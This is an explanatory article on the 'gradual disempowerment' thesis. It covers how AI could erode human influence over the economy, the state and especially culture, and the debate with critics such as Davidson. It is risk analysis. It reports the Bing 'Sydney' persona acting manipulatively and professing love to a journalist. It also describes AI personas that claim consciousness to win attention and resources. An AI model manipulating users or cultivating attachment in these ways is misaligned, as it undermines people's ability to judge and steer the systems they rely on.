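# The gradual disempowerment thesis and the loss of human influence over culture

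## Earlier warnings and the general argument of January 2025

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the systems society depends on as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power. A company hands its purchasing to an AI system because the system works faster than the staff. A ministry does the same with its casework, and a newspaper with its front page. Each decision looks sensible to the people making it. Defenders of the thesis think that enough such decisions could leave humanity with an economy, governments and a culture that no longer need people and so no longer respond to them, and that nobody could then reverse the change.

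Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a more abrupt loss of control. In the usual scenario, an AI system has goals that its makers did not intend, hides them while people can still switch it off, and then uses a jump in ability to seize power. Gradual disempowerment involves no such takeover, and users may lose influence over the larger outcome even while AI systems do what they ask.

Six researchers named the idea in January 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies its argument to the economy, culture and the state in turn. Jan Kulveit was at the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas was at Telic Research. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann of the British research agency ARIA, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and two machine learning academics, David Krueger in Montreal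 and David Duvenaud in Toronto. That July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, published an eleven-page version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It appeared as a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting an experiment.

### Forerunners

The worry predates the term "gradual disempowerment". In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways humanity might lose its future and called the slow ones "whimpers". In one of them, evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. Bostrom thought this might take a long time but still matter for near-term decisions, because the process might be impossible to halt once it had begun.

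Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, brought the worry to machine learning. He argued that training makes society better at getting "what we can measure", and that the aims nobody can measure lose out in a slow-rolling catastrophe. He was describing what would follow if researchers failed to build AI systems that try to do what people intend. The 2025 argument does not depend on that failure.

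*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a scenario in which firms automate their management and then their workforce. The automated firms prefer to deal with one another because human partners are slow. Living standards rise at first. Eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that can run without any human input, after which neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

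In essays from 2023 and 2024, the economist Robin Hanson made an argument about what he calls cultural drift that does not depend on AI. He explained in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, that competition once kept harmful customs in check, because small peasant communities lived close to starvation and those that adopted bad customs tended to lose out to their neighbours. In *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes hundreds of thousands of such cultures merging into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite culture, while wealth and peace keep nearly all of them from dying. He argues that values still change but that little now weeds out the harmful changes.

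The earlier argument closest in form is Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which separated "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses wear down a society's resilience until a modest shock brings irreversible collapse. In the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, humans can lose influence without any shock or collapse, and economic output may keep growing throughout.

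"Gradual Disempowerment" cites all of these writers. Its contribution is to trace the danger in several parts of society to a single cause, the disappearing need for people.

### The six claims

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures now broadly produce what people want. The paper calls this "alignment", the word AI researchers use for a machine that does what people want. *Societal alignment* is a clearer name for this property in economies, states and cultures. The claim is that existing institutions serve people fairly well and that nothing guarantees this, but not that they are just or satisfy everyone.

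The authors argue that societal alignment depends on explicit control and implicit alignment. *Explicit control* is deliberate steering by people through voting, boycotts, strikes, teaching and criticism. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, thought or survival. Under any constitution, a ruler who starves the farmers and soldiers soon loses the food supply and the army. The authors suspect that most people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has seen a society without it.

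The argument depends most on its next claim, that implicit alignment and explicit control both weaken when an economy or a state relies less on human labour and thought. This is true of implicit alignment almost by definition. For explicit control, the paper argues the point in its economic chapter. Unions lose leverage when an employer can turn to AI workers instead, and a boycott loses force when the people boycotting hold a small share of the money. Much of the control that looks independent therefore depends on people being needed.

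Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than people do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adding that AI removes human moderating factors and replaces the agents that underperform. Because economies, states and cultures influence each other, trouble in one can worsen the others. If all of them drift together, *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes, people would probably end up disempowered, meaning unable to command resources or influence outcomes meaningfully. In the extreme case, they might be unable to keep themselves alive. The authors call this an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

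The argument is worded more cautiously in its later steps. Systems that need people less "might" drift from what people want, and correlated drift would "likely" end in disempowerment. The argument rests on a premise that the paper assumes more than it defends, that machines will become more competitive than people in almost all social roles. Implicit alignment would survive where people stayed indispensable.

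### What being needed does for people

The American economy is the simplest example of implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour receives about 60% of US gross domestic product and that this share has held steady for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because one measures income and the other spending. In this economy, people mostly make things for other people. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they want wages, and they don't need to care whether the customer is happy. The customer has money to spend because somebody wants the customer's work.

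If AI labour replaces human labour, most wages stop, and so does much of the spending unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complicated work. *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in suggesting that AI could compete for the complicated work as well. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that did not. Some of the damage could come before AI can do the work, because companies and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to acquire.

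Wages need not fall steadily as automation advances. The paper illustrates this with a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Good pay in the early years would therefore not refute the thesis, which makes the thesis harder to test while there is still time to act on the result.

States depend on people in more ways than employers do, because they need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law without force. "Gradual Disempowerment" partly attributes the spread of schooling and political rights to this need, including in South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments educated their populations and democracy followed about two generations later. Its counter-example is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue and so needs less tax from its citizens. Such a government buys the loyalty of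 the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

The oil states are only partial evidence for the thesis. They still need human police and clerks, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that check too, through automated surveillance and autonomous military units that let a government foresee unrest and suppress it. No existing country is an example of politics without that check, so to support their full claim they have to extrapolate from states that depend less on their citizens but still need some of them.

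"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of severity in all three systems. *Relative disempowerment* leaves people well off but with a shrinking share of influence. In the economic version, labour's share of income falls towards zero while people live comfortably on investments, state payments or a basic income. Growth figures look excellent, but more and more of the activity behind them serves AI operations, such as vast computing centres working on problems that matter to no human. *Absolute disempowerment* means that people can no longer influence outcomes and may be unable to secure their basic needs. In the economic version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable while entertainment costs next to nothing.

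"Gradual Disempowerment" counts even the relative version as an enormous loss, whether or not anyone's standard of living drops, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. That is a judgement about what matters. Some readers would see the outcome as good, and someone who cares only about welfare could reject the judgement. They would still have to ask how long the comfort would last, since people with a falling share of the money would struggle to outbid others for land and power.

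### Why the three systems would not rescue one another

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons to doubt that voters could use these checks and balances to pull the economy back if AI pulled it away from human interests.

Influence between systems can serve any values. An industry can influence the public through the same channels the public uses to restrain it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape legislation and attitudes to smoking. States have also seized property and controlled information to make the seizure look legitimate. An economy that had drifted from human interests could use the same channels, and would have strong incentives to do so.

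Fixing one system can also shift the burden to another. *Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates this with an obvious remedy for AI taking over most paid work, in which the state taxes the profits and pays every citizen an income. This supports household budgets, but it leaves citizens without economic leverage over the state. Before automation, the state depended on taxes from their work, so it had to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. Now its money comes from AI, and it gains leverage over citizens because it controls the payments they live on. Their security then depends on the state's own alignment, which the automation of the army and the bureaucracy is also weakening.

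Mowshowitz, who otherwise thinks the paper understates its case, does not find the link between taxation and representation all that crucial. He thinks ordinary people have influence because they can strike, rebel or not turn up for work. This objection changes the example less than it seems to, because people whose labour nobody needs have no labour to withhold, whoever pays the taxes. The authors do not reject redistribution, and their proposals include a progressive tax on AI revenue. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that forgo the gains may fall behind those that take them.

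Other measures involve similar trade-offs. A state that protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture ends up deciding which expression is acceptable. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable to AI influence if AI has already distorted the culture that shapes their opinions.

Finally, the same incentives act on all three systems. AI companies resist regulation to protect future profits, governments compete over AI for strategic advantage, and some people who enjoy close relationships with AI systems want to reduce the stigma around those relationships. Checks and balances work best when one part of a society fails while the others stay sound, but in this case regulators, the firms they regulate and voters would all face pressure to hand over more to AI at the same time.

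### What the authors do not claim

Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability of their own for gradual disempowerment. They do quote an estimate by Andrew Critch, co-author of the production-web story, who put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out as a result, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. Mowshowitz reads "gradual" as slow only by comparison with a sudden takeover, and thinks the whole process could take just a few years.

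"Gradual Disempowerment" reports no measured loss of human influence. It proposes measures to track, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. It also acknowledges that many societal systems have no outside reference point against which to judge how well they serve people.

The argument does not require an AI system that seeks power. "Gradual Disempowerment" says that companies, governments and individuals following their own incentives would be enough, without any deliberate scheme by machines. Mowshowitz adds that the AI systems need not be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude. He thinks the argument does require owners to let their AI systems act with growing autonomy because supervision slows them down. Critics who expect human owners to stay in control dispute this premise.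 If it holds, making each AI system obey its user would not solve the problem. "Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan that would, but it maintains that people can intervene.

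## How the 2025 paper says people could lose influence over culture

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, values, social norms, art, ideologies and the everyday talk in which people argue about all of these. Culture has depended on people even more than the economy has, because until recently ideas could spread only from one person to another, and even those preserved in writing had no influence until someone read them.

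### How human hosts have kept culture in check

The paper's account of why culture has mostly served people draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out in the 1980s. A *cultural variant* is an idea, practice, belief or value that people can copy, that can change, and that competes with others. For example, one cook adds dill to a recipe for pickled cucumbers and another halves the salt. Friends and relatives copy the versions they like, and after a few decades one version appears in every cookbook while others have disappeared, without anyone having to plan it.

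Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture* (2023), divide cultural evolution into variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that different traits exist in a population, transmission means that individuals pick up traits from one another by observation or teaching, and selection means that some traits become more common than others as more people adopt them. All three changed greatly in Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China added to the variation, the printing press changed transmission, and a new taste for classical ideals changed selection.

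A cultural variant can spread without being good for anyone, as rumours do. But variants have depended on human hosts, which has limited the damage in two ways. Useful variants helped the communities that held them, so people who could preserve vegetables safely got through the winter and taught their children the method. Variants that ruined a community tended to vanish with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, required celibacy, so they had to recruit every new generation from outside, and almost none remain. This sorting between communities is called *group selection*. The limit is loose, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to suicide and genocide. They claim only that a human society that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses.

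People also steer culture on purpose. Parents and teachers choose what to pass on, critics attack what they think is false or ugly, and moderators remove posts. In the paper's terms, this is explicit control, while culture's need for living people to carry it is a form of implicit alignment.

### Replacing people as makers, transmitters, selectors and audience

AI systems have been making new cultural variants for a decade. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that, by the program's estimate, a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Brinkmann and colleagues report that professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly. Players copied some of the program's ideas and also began to find moves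 unlike either its play or their own earlier play.

People seem to have kept their influence here, because they decided which machine ideas to learn and taught them to each other. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, 2025) found the same pattern in a controlled experiment on cultural transmission. Participants kept and passed on machine-discovered strategies that were non-trivial, learnable and clearly advantageous. When machines only produce ideas, the spread of those ideas still depends on whether people find them worth learning.

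Chatbots take over some of the transmission of culture when they explain, summarise and rewrite. Brinkmann and colleagues mention language models that help revive nearly extinct languages, but they also warn that a model trained on little text from a community may remove what is distinctive in that community's writing each time it edits a document. Machines began to take over selection earlier, when search engines and social media feeds started ranking what people see. Recommendation systems also suggest whom to follow, hire or date, and so influence whom people learn from.

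The argument depends most on AI taking over the role of audience. A person who asks an assistant to summarize the morning's news leaves the reading to the assistant, and a person who confides in an AI companion hears its opinions where they might have heard a friend's. While people are the audience, anything that spreads must at least hold somebody's attention. But if one AI system writes an article, another ranks it and a third reads it on a customer's behalf, the article can spread without any person reading it or finding it true, useful or beautiful.

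This is why Kulveit and colleagues treat AI as different from earlier media. The printing press made more copies of books, but people still wrote and read them. Recommendation algorithms select from existing content, and until recently people made nearly all of that content and were the only ones consuming it. Writers and video makers do change what they make as they learn what ranks well, but the algorithms don't create any content themselves.

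According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the press more than intelligent agents, and that they summarise and reorganise what people have made, losing some detail. If so, AI would still depend on human culture. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but it is a weak counterexample because the rules of Go settle who has won, and no such rule exists for novels or moral norms. Model collapse is a technical reason to keep people involved: a model trained repeatedly on machine-made data produces a narrower and narrower range of output. Brinkmann and colleagues think machines could probably learn to preserve variety without human help. The disagreement matters because the need for fresh human material would be a kind of implicit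 alignment, which the gradual disempowerment paper expects to disappear.

### Why people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues describe three pressures to adopt AI in cultural life. The most obvious is that AI offers plenty of what other people can give only in limited amounts. Friends get tired and have their own troubles, but an AI companion is available at three in the morning. A story generator can write a bedtime story about a particular child's rabbit. None of this requires deception or bad design. Users get something they want from AI, so they give less attention to human writers and friends.

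Social defences also take time to form. People learned over many years to distrust chain letters and discount advertisements, and parents taught their children to do the same. AI systems can produce new kinds of persuasion or attachment before people have worked out how to respond to the previous ones.

Network effects also make AI systems harder to avoid. As more conversation, art and argument passes through them, people who refuse to use them are at a greater disadvantage. They may reply too slowly to take part in a debate, or find that their friends now share jokes and references that came from AI assistants.

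These pressures are plausible, but competition in culture is less severe than competition between firms. A reader loses very little by insisting on human novelists, while a company that keeps human clerks may go bankrupt. People also pay extra for live concerts and handmade furniture. The paper's case is therefore weaker for art that people value because a person made it, and stronger for news, explanation and companionship, where convenience matters more.

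### Different selection and faster selection

AI can change what spreads in a culture and how quickly it spreads. These two effects are easy to confuse because either could leave people with a culture they dislike.

In the simplest models of selection, the ratio of one variant's share to its rival's is multiplied by 1 + *s* in each round of copying, where *s* is the variant's advantage. With an advantage of 1%, the ratio doubles in about 70 rounds. That takes about 1,750 years if each round lasts a human generation of 25 years, but about ten weeks if AI systems copy, alter and rank the variants once a day. Faster copying only shortens the time this takes, whereas a change in selection alters *s* itself, so a variant that used to lose ground because it harmed its hosts may begin to gain.

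Speeding up publishing and replacing human readers with AI can each do damage alone. Suppose people remain the entire audience and still tend to click on whatever makes them angry. A publisher with AI can test thousands of headlines in an afternoon and find the most infuriating one. Now suppose the pace stays the same but AI systems do most of the reading. Texts that suit those systems would gradually displace texts that suit people. A rule that slowed publication would help in the first case but do little in the second.

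### Sydney

The paper's main example is "Sydney", a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. The chatbot was emotionally volatile and manipulative, and in one widely read conversation it told a journalist that it loved him. This behaviour emerged from training; Microsoft had not programmed it. Users who had heard of it went looking for it, and transcripts spread through social media and news stories, the kind of text developers use to train later models. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) retells the case from much the same sources and reports that researchers could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

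A pattern of behaviour had spread from one AI system to others without any developer intending it, but mostly through people. Users drew out the Sydney persona, reporters saw a good story, and readers agreed. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so the episode is evidence of a new path of transmission, but not of a culture without a human audience. A model that can play Sydney on request may also just be playing a character, as it would if someone asked for Sherlock Holmes.

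The harm was slight. Some users had unsettling conversations, and Microsoft limited the length of chats within days. Explicit control worked quickly, at least over the product, though Microsoft could not withdraw the transcripts.

### Marginal or shut out

In the relative form of cultural disempowerment, people keep their songs, friendships and beliefs, but these make up a shrinking part of a culture that AI systems mostly produce and spread. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which survive beside a dominant culture they have little power to change. The comparison fits the outcome better than the cause, because settlers took land by force and governments sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages, whereas the paper's scenario requires no coercion. In one respect, the comparison understates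 the possible loss of influence, because the dominant culture in North America still needed people to carry it on, while a culture that spread between machines would not depend on anyone's survival.

In absolute disempowerment, the more severe case, people could no longer follow the culture around them well enough to influence it, and it might promote beliefs that endanger them. In a later essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit thinks successful cultural variants would be more likely to persuade people to devote resources to spreading those variants than to destroy themselves outright.

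### Who judges the change?

Sahoo argues that the loss of influence over culture is harder to notice than the loss of a job, because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. If AI companions gradually led users to prefer AI companions, a survey would find that those users were content.

If people can lose influence over their culture and still be satisfied with it, the danger is harder to detect. The claim is also harder to test, because their satisfaction would not count as evidence against it. People's values have always come largely from the culture they grew up in. Most people now reject opinions that their great-great-grandparents held about women or religious minorities, and few regard the change as a loss of human influence. A departure from present-day preferences is therefore not enough to show disempowerment. It makes more sense to ask how the change came about,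 and whether people could have argued against it, refused it or reversed it.

Sahoo also overstates the point by writing that people cannot recognise cultural disempowerment as it happens. Parents, for example, campaign against social media feeds that their children enjoy. People can dislike how a medium is changing their tastes while the change is happening, though they may notice too late or give up.

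### Is group selection a real safeguard?

*How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) disputes the evolutionary account. It argues that Darwin's theory does not apply to culture, because natural selection requires random variation and people invent things with a purpose. To the extent that new ideas are not random, it attributes cultural change to whatever biases the variation rather than to selection. This objection need not defeat the disempowerment argument. If the source of new ideas steers culture, handing invention to AI systems would matter even if people still chose among the results.

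Group selection is more of a problem, and there is evidence that it has operated. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020) studied herding populations that have no central government and compete for livestock and pasture. It found that the reach of their cooperative norms matched the pattern of cultural differences between them, as the theory predicts. But selection between groups favours groups that persist and expand, which is only loosely connected with human welfare. A norm that helps a group win cattle need not make its members happy, and may be terrible for the neighbours.

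Selection through conflict between groups is also slow. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that better organised groups have displaced others throughout history, but notes that a trait probably needs more than 500 years to spread this way. Traits spread faster when people copy successful neighbours or move to join them. Defeated people often join the victors instead of dying, so a culture can disappear while its members survive. By that estimate, conflict, the harshest form of the safeguard, was already too slow for modern culture before AI arrived, which is close to Hanson's complaint about cultural drift.

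Smith gives more weight to deliberate repair. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, were exhausting their fishing grounds. They spent about ten years trying out rules until they found a system for sharing the grounds that benefited everyone and exposed cheats quickly. They did this without a rival village outcompeting them first. If most harmful customs end this way, the 2025 paper puts too much weight on communities dying out because of their mistakes, and its case rests more heavily on explicit control. But this kind of repair depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, as the fishermen did when the fish were running out, and having the power to change the rules. A badly drifting culture might weaken both abilities.

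### What to measure and what to do

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of widely consumed content produced mainly by AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. Sahoo turns this idea into an index of human cultural influence, a weighted average of four scores: how much popular content people make, how many decisions about distribution they make, how much cultural contact takes place between humans, and how diverse AI output is compared with local human culture. Because an average can hide a collapse in one score when others rise, Sahoo would also require a review whenever any score fell by more than a set amount within a year.

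Such figures would be useful, but they would more easily show how much AI produces than how much influence it has. If AI wrote nine-tenths of all songs, listeners could still decide which ones lasted. An algorithm could also decide which news stories people saw, even if humans wrote all of them. Whoever compiled the figures would also have to decide how to classify an essay that a person outlined and a model drafted.

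The remedies most relevant to culture are norms that favour human agency and discourage AI systems that act too independently or answer to no one. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring AI output to remain understandable to people, and building AI delegates that could represent a person's interests at machine speed. The norms would themselves be cultural variants, so they would have to spread through the same feeds and chatbots whose influence they were supposed to limit, and compete with products that many people enjoy.

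"Gradual Disempowerment" admits that limits on AI influence would mostly be stopgaps, and this applies to culture too. Cultural products cross borders easily, so a country that restricted AI companions or AI-made news would have to keep its citizens from getting them elsewhere.

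## The dispute over whether people with wealth would keep control of culture

Restrictions on AI-made culture may not fully work, but people could still shape culture by paying for what they like. Soon after the paper appeared, Jan Kulveit noticed that people kept shifting hopes of this kind from one part of society to another. An economist might accept that wages will collapse but trust the state to share out the profits, while a political scientist who doubts the state trusts civic values to hold it in check. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit called this a shell game, borrowing the phrase from another writer who had noticed that people planning how to control a superintelligent AI tend to leave the hard part to whichever component nobody is discussing.

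Kulveit presented this as a personal impression, though some co-authors had noticed similar patterns. It doesn't prove any of the specialists wrong, since the state may share out the profits. But it fits the dispute about culture fairly well, because the most detailed criticism of the cultural argument depends on the economy keeping culture under human control.

### Davidson's objections

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is a set of rough notes that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, wrote after spending a couple of days with the paper. Davidson has also written about how a few people could use AI to stage a coup.

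Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of computing power, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever remains. Either way, humans would have far more money than AI systems, although a small fraction of humans would have most of it.

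The objection applies to culture because people would still be the customers even if AI produced most of what they watch and read. A film that nobody wants to pay for loses money whether a person or a machine wrote it. Davidson extends the point to culture that passes between AI systems, arguing that if people can see it harms them, they will switch to AI systems that treat them better.

Davidson thinks some content, including TikTok, already exploits psychological weaknesses, but that people who fall for it will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, while people who choose better will prosper and be copied. This process would partly replace the old sorting between communities and, as Smith's work on imitation suggests, could work faster. It works best for harms that show up in one person's life. As a commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* pointed out, a belief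 about the future of the whole species may do its holders no immediate damage, so nobody learns to avoid it by watching them.

The other safeguard is honest advice from AI. Davidson expects dozens of people to control the leading states and AI companies. If researchers have solved AI alignment, those people could ask superintelligent assistants where their policies are heading and get a truthful answer. Gradual change would also give everyone time to understand the problem and respond, whereas a coup might leave no time.

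Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end in *power concentration*, where a few people hold nearly all influence. Most people would lose their influence then too, but humans would still be in charge. Davidson guesses, without a supporting calculation, that the disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the original paper, is far more pessimistic about the future in general. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because Duvenaud's covers every route to that outcome.

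### What Davidson concedes

Davidson agrees with the paper that the limit on harmful culture weakens once nobody needs people's labour. An ideology in favour of human extinction could then flourish more easily, since groups that promoted it would not fall behind in production. Davidson still expects consumers to reject it because they have strong instincts against dying. But Davidson thinks very anti-human cultures could evolve if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection.

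Davidson also tried to build the best case for the opposing view. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side. Candid assistants make the companies look bad, so the companies stop offering them and persuade themselves that nothing is missing. A minority still wants the truth, but it controls less than 1% of the world's wealth, and everyone else takes its warnings as insults.

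Davidson found this more convincing than expected, even assuming alignment is solved, but still did not rate it a large risk. AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and it might then also be truthful on questions they can't check. Cultures have also often changed radically because an older generation died, which would happen more slowly if people lived much longer, as Davidson expects. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but the story shows that solving alignment as a technical problem would not guarantee honest advice, because someone must also want to sell it and others must want to hear it.

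### Where consumers get their tastes

In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit objected that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. If AI produces most culture, it also influences the people whose spending is supposed to keep that culture in check.

Kulveit used Elon Musk as an example, writing that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter and even what Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replied that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, as the argument about status predicts. Davidson added that people would own the AI systems that made the culture, so they would still control the source of their own preferences. The example supports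 the claim that wealth doesn't prevent a person from being influenced by other people's ideas. It gives less support to the claim that owners as a class would lose control, because the accounts belonged to people and Musk could have stopped reading them.

Ownership protects people less if the owners mainly want money. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf asked why people already farm clickbait, and imagined companies whose AI systems compete to produce as much of it as possible, without the shareholders ever needing to see the posts. Duvenaud made a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), the published version of the August interview. Many viewers of short videos regret the time they spend watching, and many producers know what kind of content they are making, but producers who switch to long educational programmes lose their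 audience. Giving each producer an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards.

This reply is stronger than the one about Musk because it doesn't require anyone to lose control of an AI system. But it mostly describes more of a familiar problem. Another commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* observed that social media platforms already spread ideas whether or not those ideas help the people who believe them, and that the results have been bad but haven't threatened human survival. This commenter put the chance of an existentially bad version at about 10% if people can get advice from well-aligned AI.

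Wiblin raised Davidson's objection with Duvenaud. According to 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud agreed that somebody will make culture for people as long as they have money, but expected human-friendly culture to become a small niche beside a much larger and faster culture passing between machines. If people spent ten times as much on culture as they do now, while AI systems devoted a thousand times today's human total to exchanges among themselves, people would account for about 1% of the activity. They would be disempowered in relative terms even if their own books and films were better than ever. Duvenaud fears that the larger system could one day crush the niche, but Wiblin's summary also quotes him as having no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small share of the wealth forever.

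The pressure on human minds might be greatest while people still have votes or vetoes that matter, because anyone who wants more power for machines then has a strong reason to change what people think, or to create machines that count as voters. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that once people's decisions no longer matter, there may be little reason to disempower them further.

Duvenaud gave an example of an early warning from August 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o on releasing GPT-5. Many users had formed intense relationships with the old model, and their protests led the company to keep it available. Nobody had planned this, but users' affection for the model had directed more computing power to it. When Wiblin asked how this counted as disempowerment, Duvenaud conceded that it did not, because people wanted more GPT-4o and got it. The episode supports Davidson to some extent,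 since customers made a company reverse its decision. It also adds evidence to the cultural argument that people may willingly campaign for an AI system, even one that is not especially persuasive.

A commenter on Davidson's notes argued that people who favoured human interests might not need much money to compete, using the court of Louis XVI as an example. The court read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions of it. An equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats would probably have been more welcome, but wit was scarce and Voltaire had more of it than his rivals. AI could end that scarcity. If groups defending human interests paid for 1% of AI-made content and their opponents paid for 99%, the 1% might still be enough to produce equally engaging articles and films, and people could choose the ones they found more appealing.

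That would be an advantage over the eighteenth century only if people came across the pro-human work. A recommendation system could rank it too low for most people to see, and years of exposure to the other 99% could change what people found appealing. Kulveit's point about preferences applies here too.

### Ideologies that welcome replacement

AI successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit tries to explain why such a view might spread whether or not it is true.

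Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad that machines may surpass everything they are proud of, or find it painful to think about extinction. Most people have also learned to associate technology with progress, and few want to end up on the losing side of history. A story in which AI is humanity's worthy heir relieves all of this discomfort by letting people see the builders as heroes and the loss as an achievement.

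People can assemble that story from older ideas. Kulveit's examples include disgust at human cruelty, the belief that progress is inevitable, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as "mind children". Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals have also taught people to extend moral concern to outsiders, so a preference for humans can be made to look like bigotry. AI personas that claim to be conscious and form bonds with users may also help, since they can win attention and resources. However, AI companies push in the opposite direction by training their products to seem harmless, and often to deny being conscious.

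People could also relieve the discomfort by telling themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible companies to build AI first. Kulveit calls successionism a less common answer. The theory therefore better explains why people might want a comforting belief than why they would choose successionism.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that somebody could write a very similar essay about belief in AI safety, and that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Another commenter on the essay cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they know an important secret. Critics can attribute flattering motives to both sides, but explaining why a belief spreads does not show that it is false.

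Kulveit's essay begins by setting aside the question of whether successionism is true. An appendix argues against it separately, partly on the grounds that most people want their children to inherit the future and that nobody understands consciousness well enough to risk an irreversible replacement of humanity. Kulveit replied to critics that clever people can find impressive reasons for almost any position in ethics, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism the essay describes. Kulveit also conceded that using several ideologies as examples would have been fairer.

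Some people defend the view with arguments. On 30 January 2025, in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that most people don't consider that bad. The comparison is incomplete because the people who gained from the aristocracy's decline could enjoy their gains. Nobody knows whether AI systems can enjoy anything, and a theory about comforting beliefs cannot settle that question.

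Duvenaud expects the question to become political. In *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released in December 2025, he discusses how incentives for growth shape culture and why aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular.

### The Xhosa cattle killing

Kulveit returned to the subject in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, which was on the forum LessWrong by late February 2026. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now South Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. By Kulveit's account, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the community disintegrated. Nobody believes the prophecy now because, according to Kulveit, the belief died out with the community it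 destroyed.

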